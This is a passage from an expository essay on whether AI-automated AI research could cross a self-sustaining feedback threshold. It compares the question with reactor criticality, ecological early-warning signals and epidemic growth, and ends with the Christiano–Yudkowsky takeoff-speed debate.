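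Cunningham and colleagues similarly extend their condition by adding the gain from the algorithmic loop to the gains from loops in which AI raises output and the output pays for computing power and data. If the algorithmic loop contributes 0.7 and the economic loops contribute 0.4, the total is above one although neither part is. However, they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes feedback between fields of research, since better software can help to design better hardware and vice versa. In the paper's simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Because of this feedback, AI progress as a whole could be above the threshold even if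 an estimate puts the software loop alone below it.

### Several laboratories

Improvements also pass between companies, through published papers, shared software and researchers who change jobs. Burtsev represents this with a matrix, a grid of numbers in which each entry is the gain that one laboratory's improvements produce in a particular laboratory. Suppose that two laboratories, North and South, each have a gain of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's:

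| | From North's improvements | From South's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in North | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gain in South | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If North makes 100 extra improvements, they lead to 70 more at North and 40 at South. In the next round, North gets 49 from its own 70 and 16 from South's 40, for a total of 65. South gets 28 from North's 70 and 28 from its own 40, for a total of 56.

| Round | North | South | Both | North without any transfer |
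|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 | 70 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 | 49 |
| 3 | 68 | 65 | 133 | 34 |
| 4 | 74 | 73 | 146 | 24 |

The combined total grows by 10% each round, so the joint gain is 1.1, although neither laboratory is critical alone. This number is called the spectral radius of the matrix. In a symmetric case, it equals a laboratory's own gain plus the transfer it receives, here 0.7 + 0.4. North's own count falls for two rounds before it begins to rise, so an observer inside North would at first see a series that seemed to be dying out.

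Improvements have to flow both ways for this to happen. If North's improvements help South but South's never help North, the joint gain is only 0.7, however large the one-way transfer. With unequal transfers, the joint gain is 0.7 plus the square root of their product, so transfers of 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other put the pair exactly at the threshold. With more laboratories, smaller transfers are enough. Four laboratories with gains of 0.7 would reach the threshold if each received 0.1 from each of the others.

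Burtsev uses such matrices to compare ways of organising AI research. In one invented scenario, three laboratories, each below the threshold, share improvements freely. In another, rival blocs put in 50% more research effort but share less. The rival blocs reach human-level AI first, after about 9 years instead of 9.75, but then take about 4.5 years to reach superintelligence, while the laboratories that share take less than three. Greater effort brings human-level AI sooner, while stronger feedback speeds up the progress from there to superintelligence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because Burtsev also gave the rival blocs a feedback delay twice as long.

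The matrix may overstate the joint gain. In Burtsev's equations, research at a laboratory becomes harder only as that laboratory's own capability advances. But if North publishes a discovery that South was about to make, South gains less than the transfer suggests, because it has also lost one of its own easier discoveries. Until someone measures how much laboratories learn from each other, and how often they would have found the same things anyway, a finding that every laboratory is below the threshold would not show that the industry as a whole is below it.

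## Feedback below the threshold

Below the threshold, feedback still multiplies whatever researchers put in. One improvement leads to k more in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on, so the total, counting the original, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1−k)

The total improvement, T, is the original improvement, of size 1, plus all the improvements that follow from it. Those later improvements form the same series multiplied by k, so T = 1 + kT, which rearranges to T = 1/(1−k). This holds only if k is below one, because otherwise the terms do not shrink and the total has no limit.

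| Gain k | Total from one improvement | Further rounds until 90% of the total has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 |

Most of the amplification comes when the gain is close to the threshold. Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly doubles the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten. Each halving of the remaining distance to the threshold doubles the total and roughly doubles the time it takes to accumulate.

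Nuclear engineers use the same formula for a reactor with a steady neutron source. In *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, a source of 1,000 neutrons a second sustains a level of 2,500 at a k of 0.6 and 71,400 at a k of 0.986.

Even weak feedback can add up over a long period. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the gain never reaches one, yet feedback shortens the time to superintelligence from about 96 years to 74.

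### When outside effort keeps growing

AI companies do not make one improvement and then wait. They add researchers and computing power every year, and feedback amplifies the growth that results. Suppose these outside inputs alone would make research effort grow at a rate g_X. Better AI adds to research effort too. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, adds e% to effort, then total effort grows at g_X + e·g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of A. In Jones's model, efficiency eventually grows at ρ times the rate of effort, where ρ is the return to research, so:

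g_A = ρ·(g_X + e·g_A)

Going once round the loop multiplies an improvement by ρ·e, which is the gain k. Solving for g_A therefore gives:

g_A = ρ·g_X/(1−k)

The same amplification factor now applies to a growth rate. The table uses ρ = 1 and g_X = 0.7 per year, which, compounded continuously, roughly doubles effort every year.

| Gain k | Growth rate of A (per year) | A multiplies each year by | Doubling time |
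|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 2 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 7 | about 1,100 | 5 weeks |

In each row the growth rate is constant, so efficiency plotted on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. Feedback makes the line steeper without bending it. Someone who knew only that efficiency was growing at 1.4 a year could not tell whether outside effort was growing at 0.7 with a gain of 0.5, or at 1.4 with no feedback.

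The gain is also the share of growth that comes from feedback. At a gain of 0.9, nine tenths of the growth would disappear if AI stopped contributing to research. Yet all of the growth depends on outside inputs. If outside effort grew half as fast, efficiency growth would eventually halve too, from 7 to 3.5 a year.

Amplification can also distort estimates of ρ. Suppose the true ρ is 1 and the gain is 0.5, but an economist leaves AI's contribution out of research effort. The economist would divide 1.4 by 0.7 and estimate the return to research as 2, twice the true value. Multiplying this by the correct e of 0.5 gives a gain of 1, so a process halfway to the threshold appears to have reached it. Cunningham and colleagues count the computing power that runs AI for research as part of effort, which should remove some of this error, but they found no data on how much companies spend on it.

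The growth formula assumes that the gain stays constant long enough for growth to settle. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the growth rate changes at a percentage rate of λ·g_R − β·g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of total effort. Rising effort speeds growth up through the first term, and harder discoveries slow it down through the second. Near the steady rate, any gap closes at a rate of λ·g_X. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, that is 0.42 a year, so a small gap halves about every 20 months. If the gain rises faster than growth can adjust, the observed growth rate will make the threshold look further away than it is.

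The bottom row of the table is therefore hard to take as a forecast. The gain would have to stay at 0.9 for years while efficiency rose a thousandfold each year, and such a change in AI would almost certainly alter the gain.

### How reactor operators find the threshold

Reactor operators still use the inverse of the neutron count, as Fermi's team did, to predict when a reactor will become critical. In a subcritical reactor, the neutron level is the source strength divided by 1 − k. If each piece of fuel raises k by the same amount, the inverse falls in a straight line, and operators can extend that line to zero, where the reactor becomes critical.

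Reactor operators do not need to know how strong the neutron source is. In DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, they divide a reference count, taken before they begin, by the current count, so the unknown source strength cancels out.

The counts below are invented. Two reactors will become critical at 50 fuel elements, but their operators do not know this. They load ten elements at a time and make each prediction of the critical number by extending a line through the last two inverse ratios to zero.

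| Fuel elements | Reactor 1: count | Inverse ratio | Predicted critical load | Reactor 2: count | Inverse ratio | Predicted critical load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 | – | 100 | 1.00 | – |
| 20 | 133 | 0.75 | 50 | 111 | 0.90 | 110 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.50 | 50 | 143 | 0.70 | 65 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.25 | 50 | 250 | 0.40 | 53 |

In Reactor 1, every element raises k equally, so two counts are enough to find the threshold. In Reactor 2, later elements raise k more than earlier ones, so every prediction of the threshold is too high. After 20 elements, the operators of Reactor 2 expect to need another 90. If they followed a rule of adding no more than half the predicted number, they could still add 45, but 30 more are enough to make the reactor critical.

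The Budapest University of Technology and Economics warns students about this error in a laboratory guide (BME, 2020). It can happen if the most effective fuel elements go in last, or if the detector is badly placed to register the effect of the first few. According to the guide, the resulting overestimate of the fuel required could lead to "dangerous conclusions".

The worked example in DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* shows a milder version, in which operators withdraw control rods instead of adding fuel. A line through the first two readings reaches zero at 22 inches of withdrawal, but the later readings point to about 13. Operators therefore have to withdraw the rods in small steps and redraw the line after each one. They also have to wait longer for the count to settle as k approaches one, because a reading taken too early is too low and again makes the threshold look too far away.

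Despite these problems, the method is routine. *1/M Plot*, an online reference page on nuclear power, describes how operators of pressurised-water reactors monitor the inverse ratio while loading the core, so that an alarm can warn them of an unexpected approach to criticality in time to stop it.

### What an AI equivalent would plot

For AI research, outside effort plays the part of the neutron source and growth in algorithmic efficiency plays the part of the count. Rearranging the growth formula gives:

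g_X/g_A = (1−k)/ρ

The left-hand side is the ratio of the growth that people put in to the growth that comes out. With a ρ of 1, it is 1 when there is no feedback, 0.5 at a gain of 0.5 and 0.1 at a gain of 0.9. If ρ is constant, the ratio reaches zero at the threshold whatever the value of ρ, which is an advantage because estimates of ρ are so uncertain.

The horizontal axis is more of a problem. Operators can count fuel elements, but AI research has no obvious equivalent. One could use the share of research tasks that AI performs, or a score on an index of capabilities. The line would be straight only if equal steps on that axis added equal amounts to the gain, and nobody knows of an axis with this property. The tasks that people still do may hold up research, in which case automating the last few could raise the gain more than automating all the earlier ones. Anyone extrapolating from early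 data would then make the same mistake as the operators of Reactor 2.

A reactor's source is also steady, whereas outside effort in AI depends on investors and chip supplies. Suppose companies suddenly start to expand their computing power twice as fast. Outside effort immediately grows faster, but efficiency takes years to respond fully. For a while the ratio rises, as if AI research had moved away from the threshold, although the gain has not changed.

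Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct approach: estimating the three elasticities whose product is the gain, tracking that product over time and extrapolating to when it might cross one. They call this arguably the most important empirical exercise for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration will occur. They measure one of the three, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, which still assumes that growth has roughly settled. The approach also needs data that companies mostly keep private, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows in their laboratories, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and how much AI contributes to the research. Predicting when the product will reach one also requires an assumption about how quickly it will rise.

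### Slower recovery near a threshold

The speed of recovery from a disturbance is another clue to how close the threshold is. Below the threshold, a laboratory's lead from one lucky discovery fades, but it fades more slowly the closer the gain is to one, an effect called critical slowing down. At a gain of 0.5, the lead halves in one round. At 0.9, halving takes almost seven rounds, and at 0.99 it takes 69.

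The time an ecosystem takes to recover from a small disturbance is the inverse of its recovery rate. As the ecosystem approaches a tipping point, where its present state stops being stable, the recovery rate falls to zero and the recovery time grows without limit. Physicists first identified this effect in magnets close to the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and ecologists later applied the idea to lakes, forests and fisheries. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the theory.

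Nobody has to disturb the ecosystem on purpose, because weather and chance do so all the time. In the simplest model, each round's deviation from normal is k times the previous deviation plus a new random shock. Two statistics then rise as k approaches one:

- Autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before it, equals k.
- Variance, the size of the fluctuations, equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − k². It is 1.3 times the variance of the shocks at a k of 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99.

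Analysts usually calculate these statistics over a moving window of recent data and look for an upward trend. Similarly, reactor physicists can estimate how far a small reactor is from critical by comparing the variance of its neutron count with the mean.

The method needs a lot of data. With 20 observations, the estimate of an autocorrelation whose true value is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.19, so an analyst would struggle to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8 even with perfect measurements.

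### How well the warnings work

The best-known success is a lake experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011). The team set out to change the food web of a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. The lake had 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator, and the team added 42 more in three batches over two summers. The bass bred and the small fish declined. By about August 2010, the lake resembled a nearby lake that already had many bass and that the team had left alone for comparison.

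The team measured chlorophyll, an indicator of the amount of algae, as often as every five minutes. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake in the summer of 2009, more than a year before the change was complete. The variance was high, the autocorrelation came close to one and the estimated recovery rate fell almost to zero. The comparison lake did not show the same pattern.

The signals gave a correct warning and no false alarm, but only in one pair of lakes and under conditions that Carpenter and colleagues called ideal. They changed one lake slowly compared with how fast its plankton responded, and the other lake had the same weather. They warned that the signals may fail if something pushes a system across its threshold too fast or if measurement errors are large. The signals also appeared when the food web was already changing, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could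 have used the warning to stop the change.

Ordinary monitoring data gave much worse results. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested indicators on long-term plankton records from nine lakes, divided into 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Even with the data processing that worked best for each indicator, most predicted the changes no better than chance. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points did poorly.

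One reason may be that few of the changes were critical transitions, the type for which the theory predicts slower recovery. O'Brien and colleagues classified only four of the total phytoplankton and total zooplankton records from the nine lakes as showing critical transitions. An abrupt change can also result from a sudden change in conditions, in which case the theory doesn't predict that the ecosystem will recover more slowly beforehand.

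Warning signals that detect collapses also produce false alarms. In experiments on collapsing populations, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a sensitive alarm gave up to 16 days' notice but had a false-positive rate above 50%. A stricter alarm cut that rate to about 10% and still detected up to 65% of the collapses. Suppose those rates held for 100 populations, ten of them heading for collapse. The stricter alarm would detect at most six or seven of the collapses and go off for about nine of the healthy populations, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

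Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs even though no critical transition is coming. Conversely, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe transitions that come without the signs, either because a random shock triggers the transition early or because conditions change faster than the system can follow. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

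### Would recovery slow down in AI research?

Unlike a lake, AI research changes pace as it nears the threshold. In Burtsev's model, if improvements feed back without delay, a small lead fades at a rate proportional to 1 − k times the pace of research, or β·(1−k)·g_A in Jones's symbols. If the pace were fixed, recovery would therefore slow near the threshold, as it does in ecology.

But on the steady growth path, the pace is ρ·g_X/(1−k), which rises as the gain approaches one. Substituting this into the recovery rate cancels the factor of 1 − k and leaves λ·g_X, which does not depend on the gain because, as the gain rises, each round removes less of the lead but the rounds come proportionally faster.

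The cancellation is exact only if improvements feed back without delay. In practice an improvement may have to wait for the next model, and a round then takes at least as long as that wait, however fast research becomes. The last column of the table adds a delay of half a year, the value Burtsev uses in the main scenarios. It shows how long a lead takes to halve if λ and β are both 0.6 and outside effort grows at 0.7 a year. In the fixed-pace column, efficiency grows at 0.7 a year at every gain.

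| Gain k | Fixed pace, no delay | Steady growth path, no delay | Steady growth path, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.9 | 16.5 years | 1.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.99 | 165 years | 1.7 years | 36 years |

Whether recovery slows down depends on which loops matter most. If AI mainly improves software that it can use at once, leads could keep fading at the usual speed right up to the threshold, and normal recovery would be no evidence of safety. If most improvements have to wait for a new model, recovery would slow down, but at a gain of 0.9 someone would have to follow a lead for about five years to see it halve. Faster progress would be far easier to notice, because on the steady path progress at a gain of 0.9 would be five times as fast as at 0.5.

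Variance is no better as an indicator. When research is faster, the same percentage shock to productivity produces a larger swing in efficiency, so fluctuations could grow simply because companies had expanded their outside effort more quickly.

A better test might measure recovery per doubling of efficiency instead of per year, since this removes the effect of a changing pace. With no delay and a β of 0.6, a lead shrinks by 34% per doubling if there is no feedback, by 19% at a gain of 0.5 and by 4% at 0.9. The test would require comparing two research programmes that differed in a single known improvement. Real laboratories differ in many ways, and a lead can disappear because a rival has copied the improvement.

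AI research also has no equivalent of Carpenter's second lake. The leading AI companies all use AI in their research, and a chip shortage or a rush of investment affects them together, so no comparable industry without the feedback exists to show which fluctuations come from outside. Observations are also scarce. If a round takes half a year, collecting 20 observations would take ten years, and even that many could barely distinguish a gain of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

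## Why growth just above the threshold looks negligible

A new disease can spread for weeks, and sometimes years, before anyone notices it, even if each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last. Models of this early spread are mathematically similar to Burtsev's model of AI research, and epidemiologists can compare them with real outbreaks.

### How fast an outbreak grows

In epidemiology, the counterpart of the gain is the reproduction number R. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) defines it as the number of further infections that arise from a typical case. Like the gain, R has a threshold of one. An outbreak's speed also depends on the generation time T, which for a disease is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes.

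Suppose that every generation takes exactly T. The number of new infections then rises by a factor of R in each interval of length T. Exponential growth at a rate s gives a rise of e^(sT) over the same interval, so R = e^(sT), and therefore:

s = ln(R)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table follows an outbreak from a single case, with a generation time of five days and no chance variation.

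| Generation | Day | New cases at R = 1.1 | At R = 1.5 | At R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1.6 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 75 | 4.2 | 438 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 100 | 6.7 | 3,325 | 1,048,576 |

At an R of 1.1, the outbreak still produces fewer than seven cases per generation after 100 days. Even at an R of 2, it looks trivial for the first few weeks.

Real generation times vary, so for a given R and average generation time, an outbreak grows somewhat faster than the formula predicts, because early infections speed growth more than late ones slow it. The correction can be small. For the 1918 influenza, Wallinga and Lipsitch calculate an R of 1.77 from the formula and 1.73 from the observed spread of generation times.

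The generation time can matter more than R. Wallinga and Lipsitch also give the example of a hepatitis C epidemic that grew by about 10% a year, with a generation time of around 20 years. Its R was 2.9 by one standard equation and 6.8 by another, both far above the threshold, yet the epidemic took about seven years to double.

### Why outbreaks above the threshold die out

R is an average, and an outbreak that starts with one person may not get the average. Suppose each infected person has a 50% chance of infecting three others and a 50% chance of infecting nobody. R is 1.5, but half of all outbreaks end with the first case. Others end later. If q is the probability that an outbreak eventually dies out, then either the first person infects nobody, or that person infects three people and all three of their chains die out:

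q = 0.5 + 0.5·q³

The solution below one is about 0.62, so 62% of outbreaks die out even though R is well above one.

An outbreak is more likely to die out by chance when the disease spreads unevenly. If one infected person in ten infects 15 others and the rest infect nobody, R is still 1.5, but about 94% of outbreaks die out. If infections instead occur independently at random, the probability q that an outbreak dies out is given by q = e^(−R(1−q)), which is 42% at an R of 1.5 and 82% at an R of 1.1. Someone watching a disease with an R of 1.1 would therefore mostly see small clusters that died out, much as they would if R were 0.9.

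### The first weeks of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan described the first cluster of COVID-19 cases in late December 2019. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) estimated how long the virus had already been spreading by comparing 583 viral genomes collected in China up to April 2020. The virus picks up mutations at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between genomes indicate how long ago they shared an ancestor. The best estimate for that ancestor was 9 December, with a range from 17 November to 20 December.

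The outbreak must have begun before then, because the scientific literature already included a patient from 1 December, and newspapers had reported government records of cases going back to 17 November. The earliest branches of the virus's family tree had probably died out before anyone sampled them.

To estimate the missing time, Pekar and colleagues simulated epidemics that began with one infected person and spread as the virus had in Wuhan before the lockdown. The epidemics that took off doubled about every 4.1 days. They then combined the simulations with the genetic dates, keeping only combinations consistent with the first reported case. They concluded that the first person caught the virus around 4 November, and probably no earlier than mid-October. If the newspaper reports were wrong and the first case was the one on 1 December, the estimate moves to about 17 November.

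In the main analysis, the virus had infected about four people by 17 November and nine by 1 December. By the start of January, it had infected about 1,000 people in Wuhan, according to an estimate that the team cites. The virus did not have to become more infectious to reach that number, because going from nine infections to 1,000 takes just under seven doublings, or about four weeks at 4.1 days each. In the simulations, hospital admissions did not rise noticeably until mid to late December.

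These early numbers, including the four people infected by 17 November, are model estimates rather than counted cases. But the estimated date changed little when the team varied the speed of transmission and the number of contacts people had.

About 70% of the simulated epidemics died out, typically after a single infection and never after more than 44. In the same group's later simulations, in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, 78% died out. Those failed outbreaks averaged about two infections each, and such outbreaks would be easy to miss.

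When Pekar and colleagues removed the highly connected people who cause superspreading, more epidemics died out (84%), which seems to contradict the arithmetic of uneven spread. The likely explanation is that they held the average number of contacts constant, not R. Highly connected people are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on, so removing them lowers R.

Slower growth can hide an outbreak for much longer. *Genomics reveals zoonotic and sustained human mpox spread in West Africa* (Parker, Omah and colleagues, 2025) used viral genomes to trace a human epidemic of mpox, a disease related to smallpox, to southern Nigeria in about August 2014. Nigeria detected the epidemic three years later, when it was already spreading in at least a dozen states. A branch of it spread around the world in 2022.

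Nigeria's mpox epidemic doubled only about every 2.6 years, according to *Genomic epidemiology of the 2025 mpox epidemic in Sierra Leone* (Campbell, Sandi et al., 2026). A descendant of the Nigerian virus doubled about every three weeks in Sierra Leone. It spread unnoticed for about three months and had caused more than 5,000 confirmed cases by August 2025. If a generation took two weeks in both countries, those doubling times would correspond to an R of about 1.01 in Nigeria and 1.6 in Sierra Leone.

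### Growth against a background

COVID-19 reached Washington State during the influenza season, so even rapid growth in cases barely changed the total number of people with coughs and fevers. In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) analysed 455 viral genomes and found that most descended from a single introduction. Cases from that introduction doubled about every 3.4 days, and the virus had been spreading for three to six weeks when doctors identified the first patient without a relevant travel history on 28 February 2020.

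Health authorities were already tracking respiratory symptoms in Seattle and many other places. There was so much influenza that this tracking detected no unusual trend, according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bedford and colleagues estimate that on 1 March about 4.5% of people had an influenza-like illness and about 0.05% had COVID-19. The virus was in only 1.1% of samples from people with acute respiratory illness. At a doubling time of 3.4 days, COVID-19 would have needed another 22 days, or about 6.5 doublings, to become as common as all other causes of influenza-like illness combined.

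A specific test could find the virus much earlier. The Seattle Flu Study had collected respiratory samples for another purpose. All 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February tested negative. One from 21 February tested positive, as did another 64 by mid-March.

Feedback in AI research also starts against a background, and a much larger one, because growing outside effort would keep AI improving quickly even without the feedback. A small self-amplifying effect has to grow for a long time before it visibly changes the total.

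### Burtsev's equation with a delay

Burtsev models how fast such an effect grows. An improvement cannot help with research until it reaches a working system, so Burtsev includes a delay, τ, in the equation for progress:

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

x is AI's research capability on a logarithmic scale, and dx/dt is the pace of progress. r is the baseline productivity from effort outside the loop, and f(x) falls as research gets harder. The last factor, e^Φ, is the boost from AI's help. It depends on how capable AI was at time t − τ, because newer improvements have not yet come into use.

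Suppose that someone makes a small extra improvement, ξ. Its later effect follows a simpler equation:

dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vσk · ξ(t−τ)

Here v is the current pace of progress, σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises, and k is the gain. The first term shrinks the lead, and the second adds to it in proportion to its size one delay earlier. When k = 1, the two terms cancel for a constant lead, so it stays constant.

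To find the growth rate, suppose that the lead grows in proportion to e^(st). Substituting this into the equation gives s + vσ = vσk·e^(−sτ). Near the threshold s is small, so e^(−sτ) is close to 1 − sτ, and rearranging gives:

s ≈ vσ(k−1)/(1+vσkτ)

The numerator is zero at the threshold and rises smoothly above it, so nothing jumps when the gain passes one.

This example assumes vσ = 1 a year, so a lead would halve in about eight months without feedback. In Jones's model, that value corresponds to efficiency rising about fivefold a year if β is 0.6. With Burtsev's half-year delay and a gain of 1.1, the growth rate s is 0.1/1.55, or about 0.065 a year, and the effect takes about 11 years to double. At a gain of 1.5, s is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29 a year, and doubling takes about 2.4 years.

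| Gain k | Doubling time with no delay | With a half-year delay | Shortest possible with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 35 years | 52 years | 17.5 years |
| 1.1 | 6.9 years | 11 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | 3.5 years | 5.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 10 months |

Near the threshold, as in an epidemic, the growth rate is close to (k−1)/T, where the generation time T is τ + 1/(vσ). In this example T is a year and a half, because an improvement takes half a year to come into use and then, on average, another year to lead to further improvements.

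Faster research shortens the second part of the generation time but leaves the delay unchanged. If research becomes extremely fast, the lead grows by a factor of k during each delay, so its growth rate approaches ln(k)/τ. This is the epidemic formula with the delay as the generation time, and it gives the last column of the table. At a gain of 1.1 and a half-year delay, the lead would take at least 3.6 years to double, however many researchers or chips were added, unless they also raised the gain or shortened the delay.

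Suppose a new AI tool makes progress 1% faster, and this effect grows through feedback. The effect has to double between six and seven times before the overall pace of progress doubles. COVID-19 needed about as many doublings to match the other respiratory illnesses in Seattle, which would have taken 22 days. The AI effect would need roughly 16 years at a gain of 1.5 and 71 years at a gain of 1.1. These figures show how little happens while the gain remains just above one, but they are not forecasts, because the gain is unlikely to stay constant for so long.

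In Burtsev's scenario with a starting gain of 0.75, the formulas imply that the gain peaks at about 1.06 and stays above one for about five years. The pace of progress changes by less than 2% during those years, so progress would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Yet feedback in that scenario cuts the time AI takes to reach the level Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 13. Because research gets harder, the pace of progress would otherwise have fallen by three quarters over that stretch of capability, but with feedback it falls by only about 15%. To notice the effect, an observer would need to know how much progress would have slowed without feedback. Much of the benefit comes before the gain reaches one, so crossing the threshold does not account for the speedup in this scenario.

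### The shape of hyperbolic growth

Even once feedback dominates progress, growth can look modest for most of the time before an explosion. Ord's equation from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, dA/dt = c·A^p, gives a hyperbola whenever p is above one. The curve steepens toward a vertical asymptote at a particular date, t*.

The simplest case is p = 2. The inverse of efficiency, 1/A, then falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. Halfway to t*, 1/A has halved, so A has only doubled. A has risen tenfold at 90% of the way and a hundredfold at 99%. If t* were 20 years away, efficiency would reach these three levels after 10, 18 and 19.8 years.

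Most models of AI research are much closer to exponential growth than this. With p at 1.1, as in the earlier fully automated example with a gain of 1.2, efficiency rises about a thousandfold by the halfway point. But the percentage growth rate changes slowly at first. For any p above one, it doubles by the halfway point, then reaches 10 times its initial value at 90% of the way and 100 times at 99%.

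The table shows what this means at a p of 1.1 if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Share of the time to the asymptote | Growth rate compared with the start | Next doubling takes | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 12 months | 15 years |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 90% | 10 | 5 weeks | 18 months |
| 99% | 100 | 4 days | 8 weeks |

After three years on this path, efficiency would be about 9.4 times its starting level, compared with eight times if it had kept doubling every year. Rough estimates of algorithmic efficiency could easily miss this gap. Ord similarly argues that in all such feedback models, slight differences near the borderline lead to very different futures, while measurements of AI capability are noisy. If the measurements put AI research near the borderline, it will be hard to tell from them which side it is on.

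By the halfway point, the acceleration should be easier to notice, since efficiency would be doubling every six months instead of every year. An observer would still have to rule out faster investment as the cause.

This part of the argument does not depend on the asymptote, because the long, flat part of the curve comes well before the limits that would prevent infinite growth. Ord expects any real process to depart from the curve before t*, and shows that a fixed delay in the loop removes the asymptote altogether.

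### Counting cases and counting improvements

The growth would be harder to detect than the comparison with epidemics suggests. A laboratory test can distinguish COVID-19 from influenza, however common influenza is, but no test can separate the progress that AI caused from the rest. If a researcher uses an AI system to find a way of training models 10% more cheaply, measuring AI's contribution would require knowing what the researcher would have found without it, which nobody observes.

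Case counts are far from complete. According to the modelling in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, surveillance in Europe and the United States detected only 1 to 4 of every 100 infections by early March 2020. Campbell and colleagues estimate that Sierra Leone had about 10,400 mpox cases, twice the confirmed number. But an incomplete count still gives the right growth rate if the share of cases detected stays constant. To calculate such a rate, AI companies would need a comparable series of counts of AI-caused improvements.

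Viruses also carry a record of their spread. A human antiviral defence leaves a characteristic type of mutation in the mpox virus. Parker and colleagues found that this type made up about 74% of mutations in the human epidemic but only 9% in the rest of the virus's family tree. This difference helped them work out, years afterwards, when human transmission began. A more efficient training method contains no similar trace of whether AI helped to produce it or which earlier improvements made it possible. Company records might preserve some of this history, but only if someone kept track of how each result came about.

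Chance extinction probably matters less for AI than for a virus. A few failed attempts at self-improvement are weak evidence that the average gain is below one, just as a few failed outbreaks are weak evidence that R is. But a large company works on many improvements at once. If 20 independent chains of improvements each had an 82% chance of dying out, there would be only about a 2% chance that all of them did. Luck would matter more if progress depended on a few major breakthroughs.

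Unlike epidemiologists, who cannot deliberately infect people to study how a disease spreads, AI companies can run controlled experiments. A company can give an AI tool to some of its researchers, withhold it from others and compare their results. A single comparison would measure only how much AI helps at that moment. Burtsev argues that the informative sign is whether each increase in AI's research capability is becoming more effective at producing the next. To detect that, a company would have to repeat the experiment across several generations of models.

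## Whether the gain creeps or jumps across the threshold

At a constant gain of 1.1, a small boost from AI would take decades to show in the overall pace of progress. But the gain should rise as AI takes on more of the research, and how fast it rises largely determines how long the quiet period lasts. If the gain takes ten years to climb from near zero to the threshold of one, feedback has time to speed up progress well before then. If the climb takes a few months, progress may still look ordinary when the gain crosses the threshold.

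The best-known dispute over which is more likely is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff. Christiano argued for a gradual rise in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two argued about it directly that evening. They talk past each other for much of the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), but they come close to identifying what they disagree about.

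### Christiano's case for a gradual rise

Christiano argues that before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will have visible effects of its own. He also argues that if it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

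Christiano supposes that human researchers double AI's capability every year, and that AI's own contribution to the research grows smoothly from nothing. AI would then overtake the humans when it contributed about as much as they did, and so could also double its capability in about a year. He asks why it should overtake them only when it can double its capability in ten seconds. He compares that expectation to predicting that human culture would become infinitely fast before it overtook biological evolution, when the obvious prediction is that culture would overtake evolution once it was as fast.

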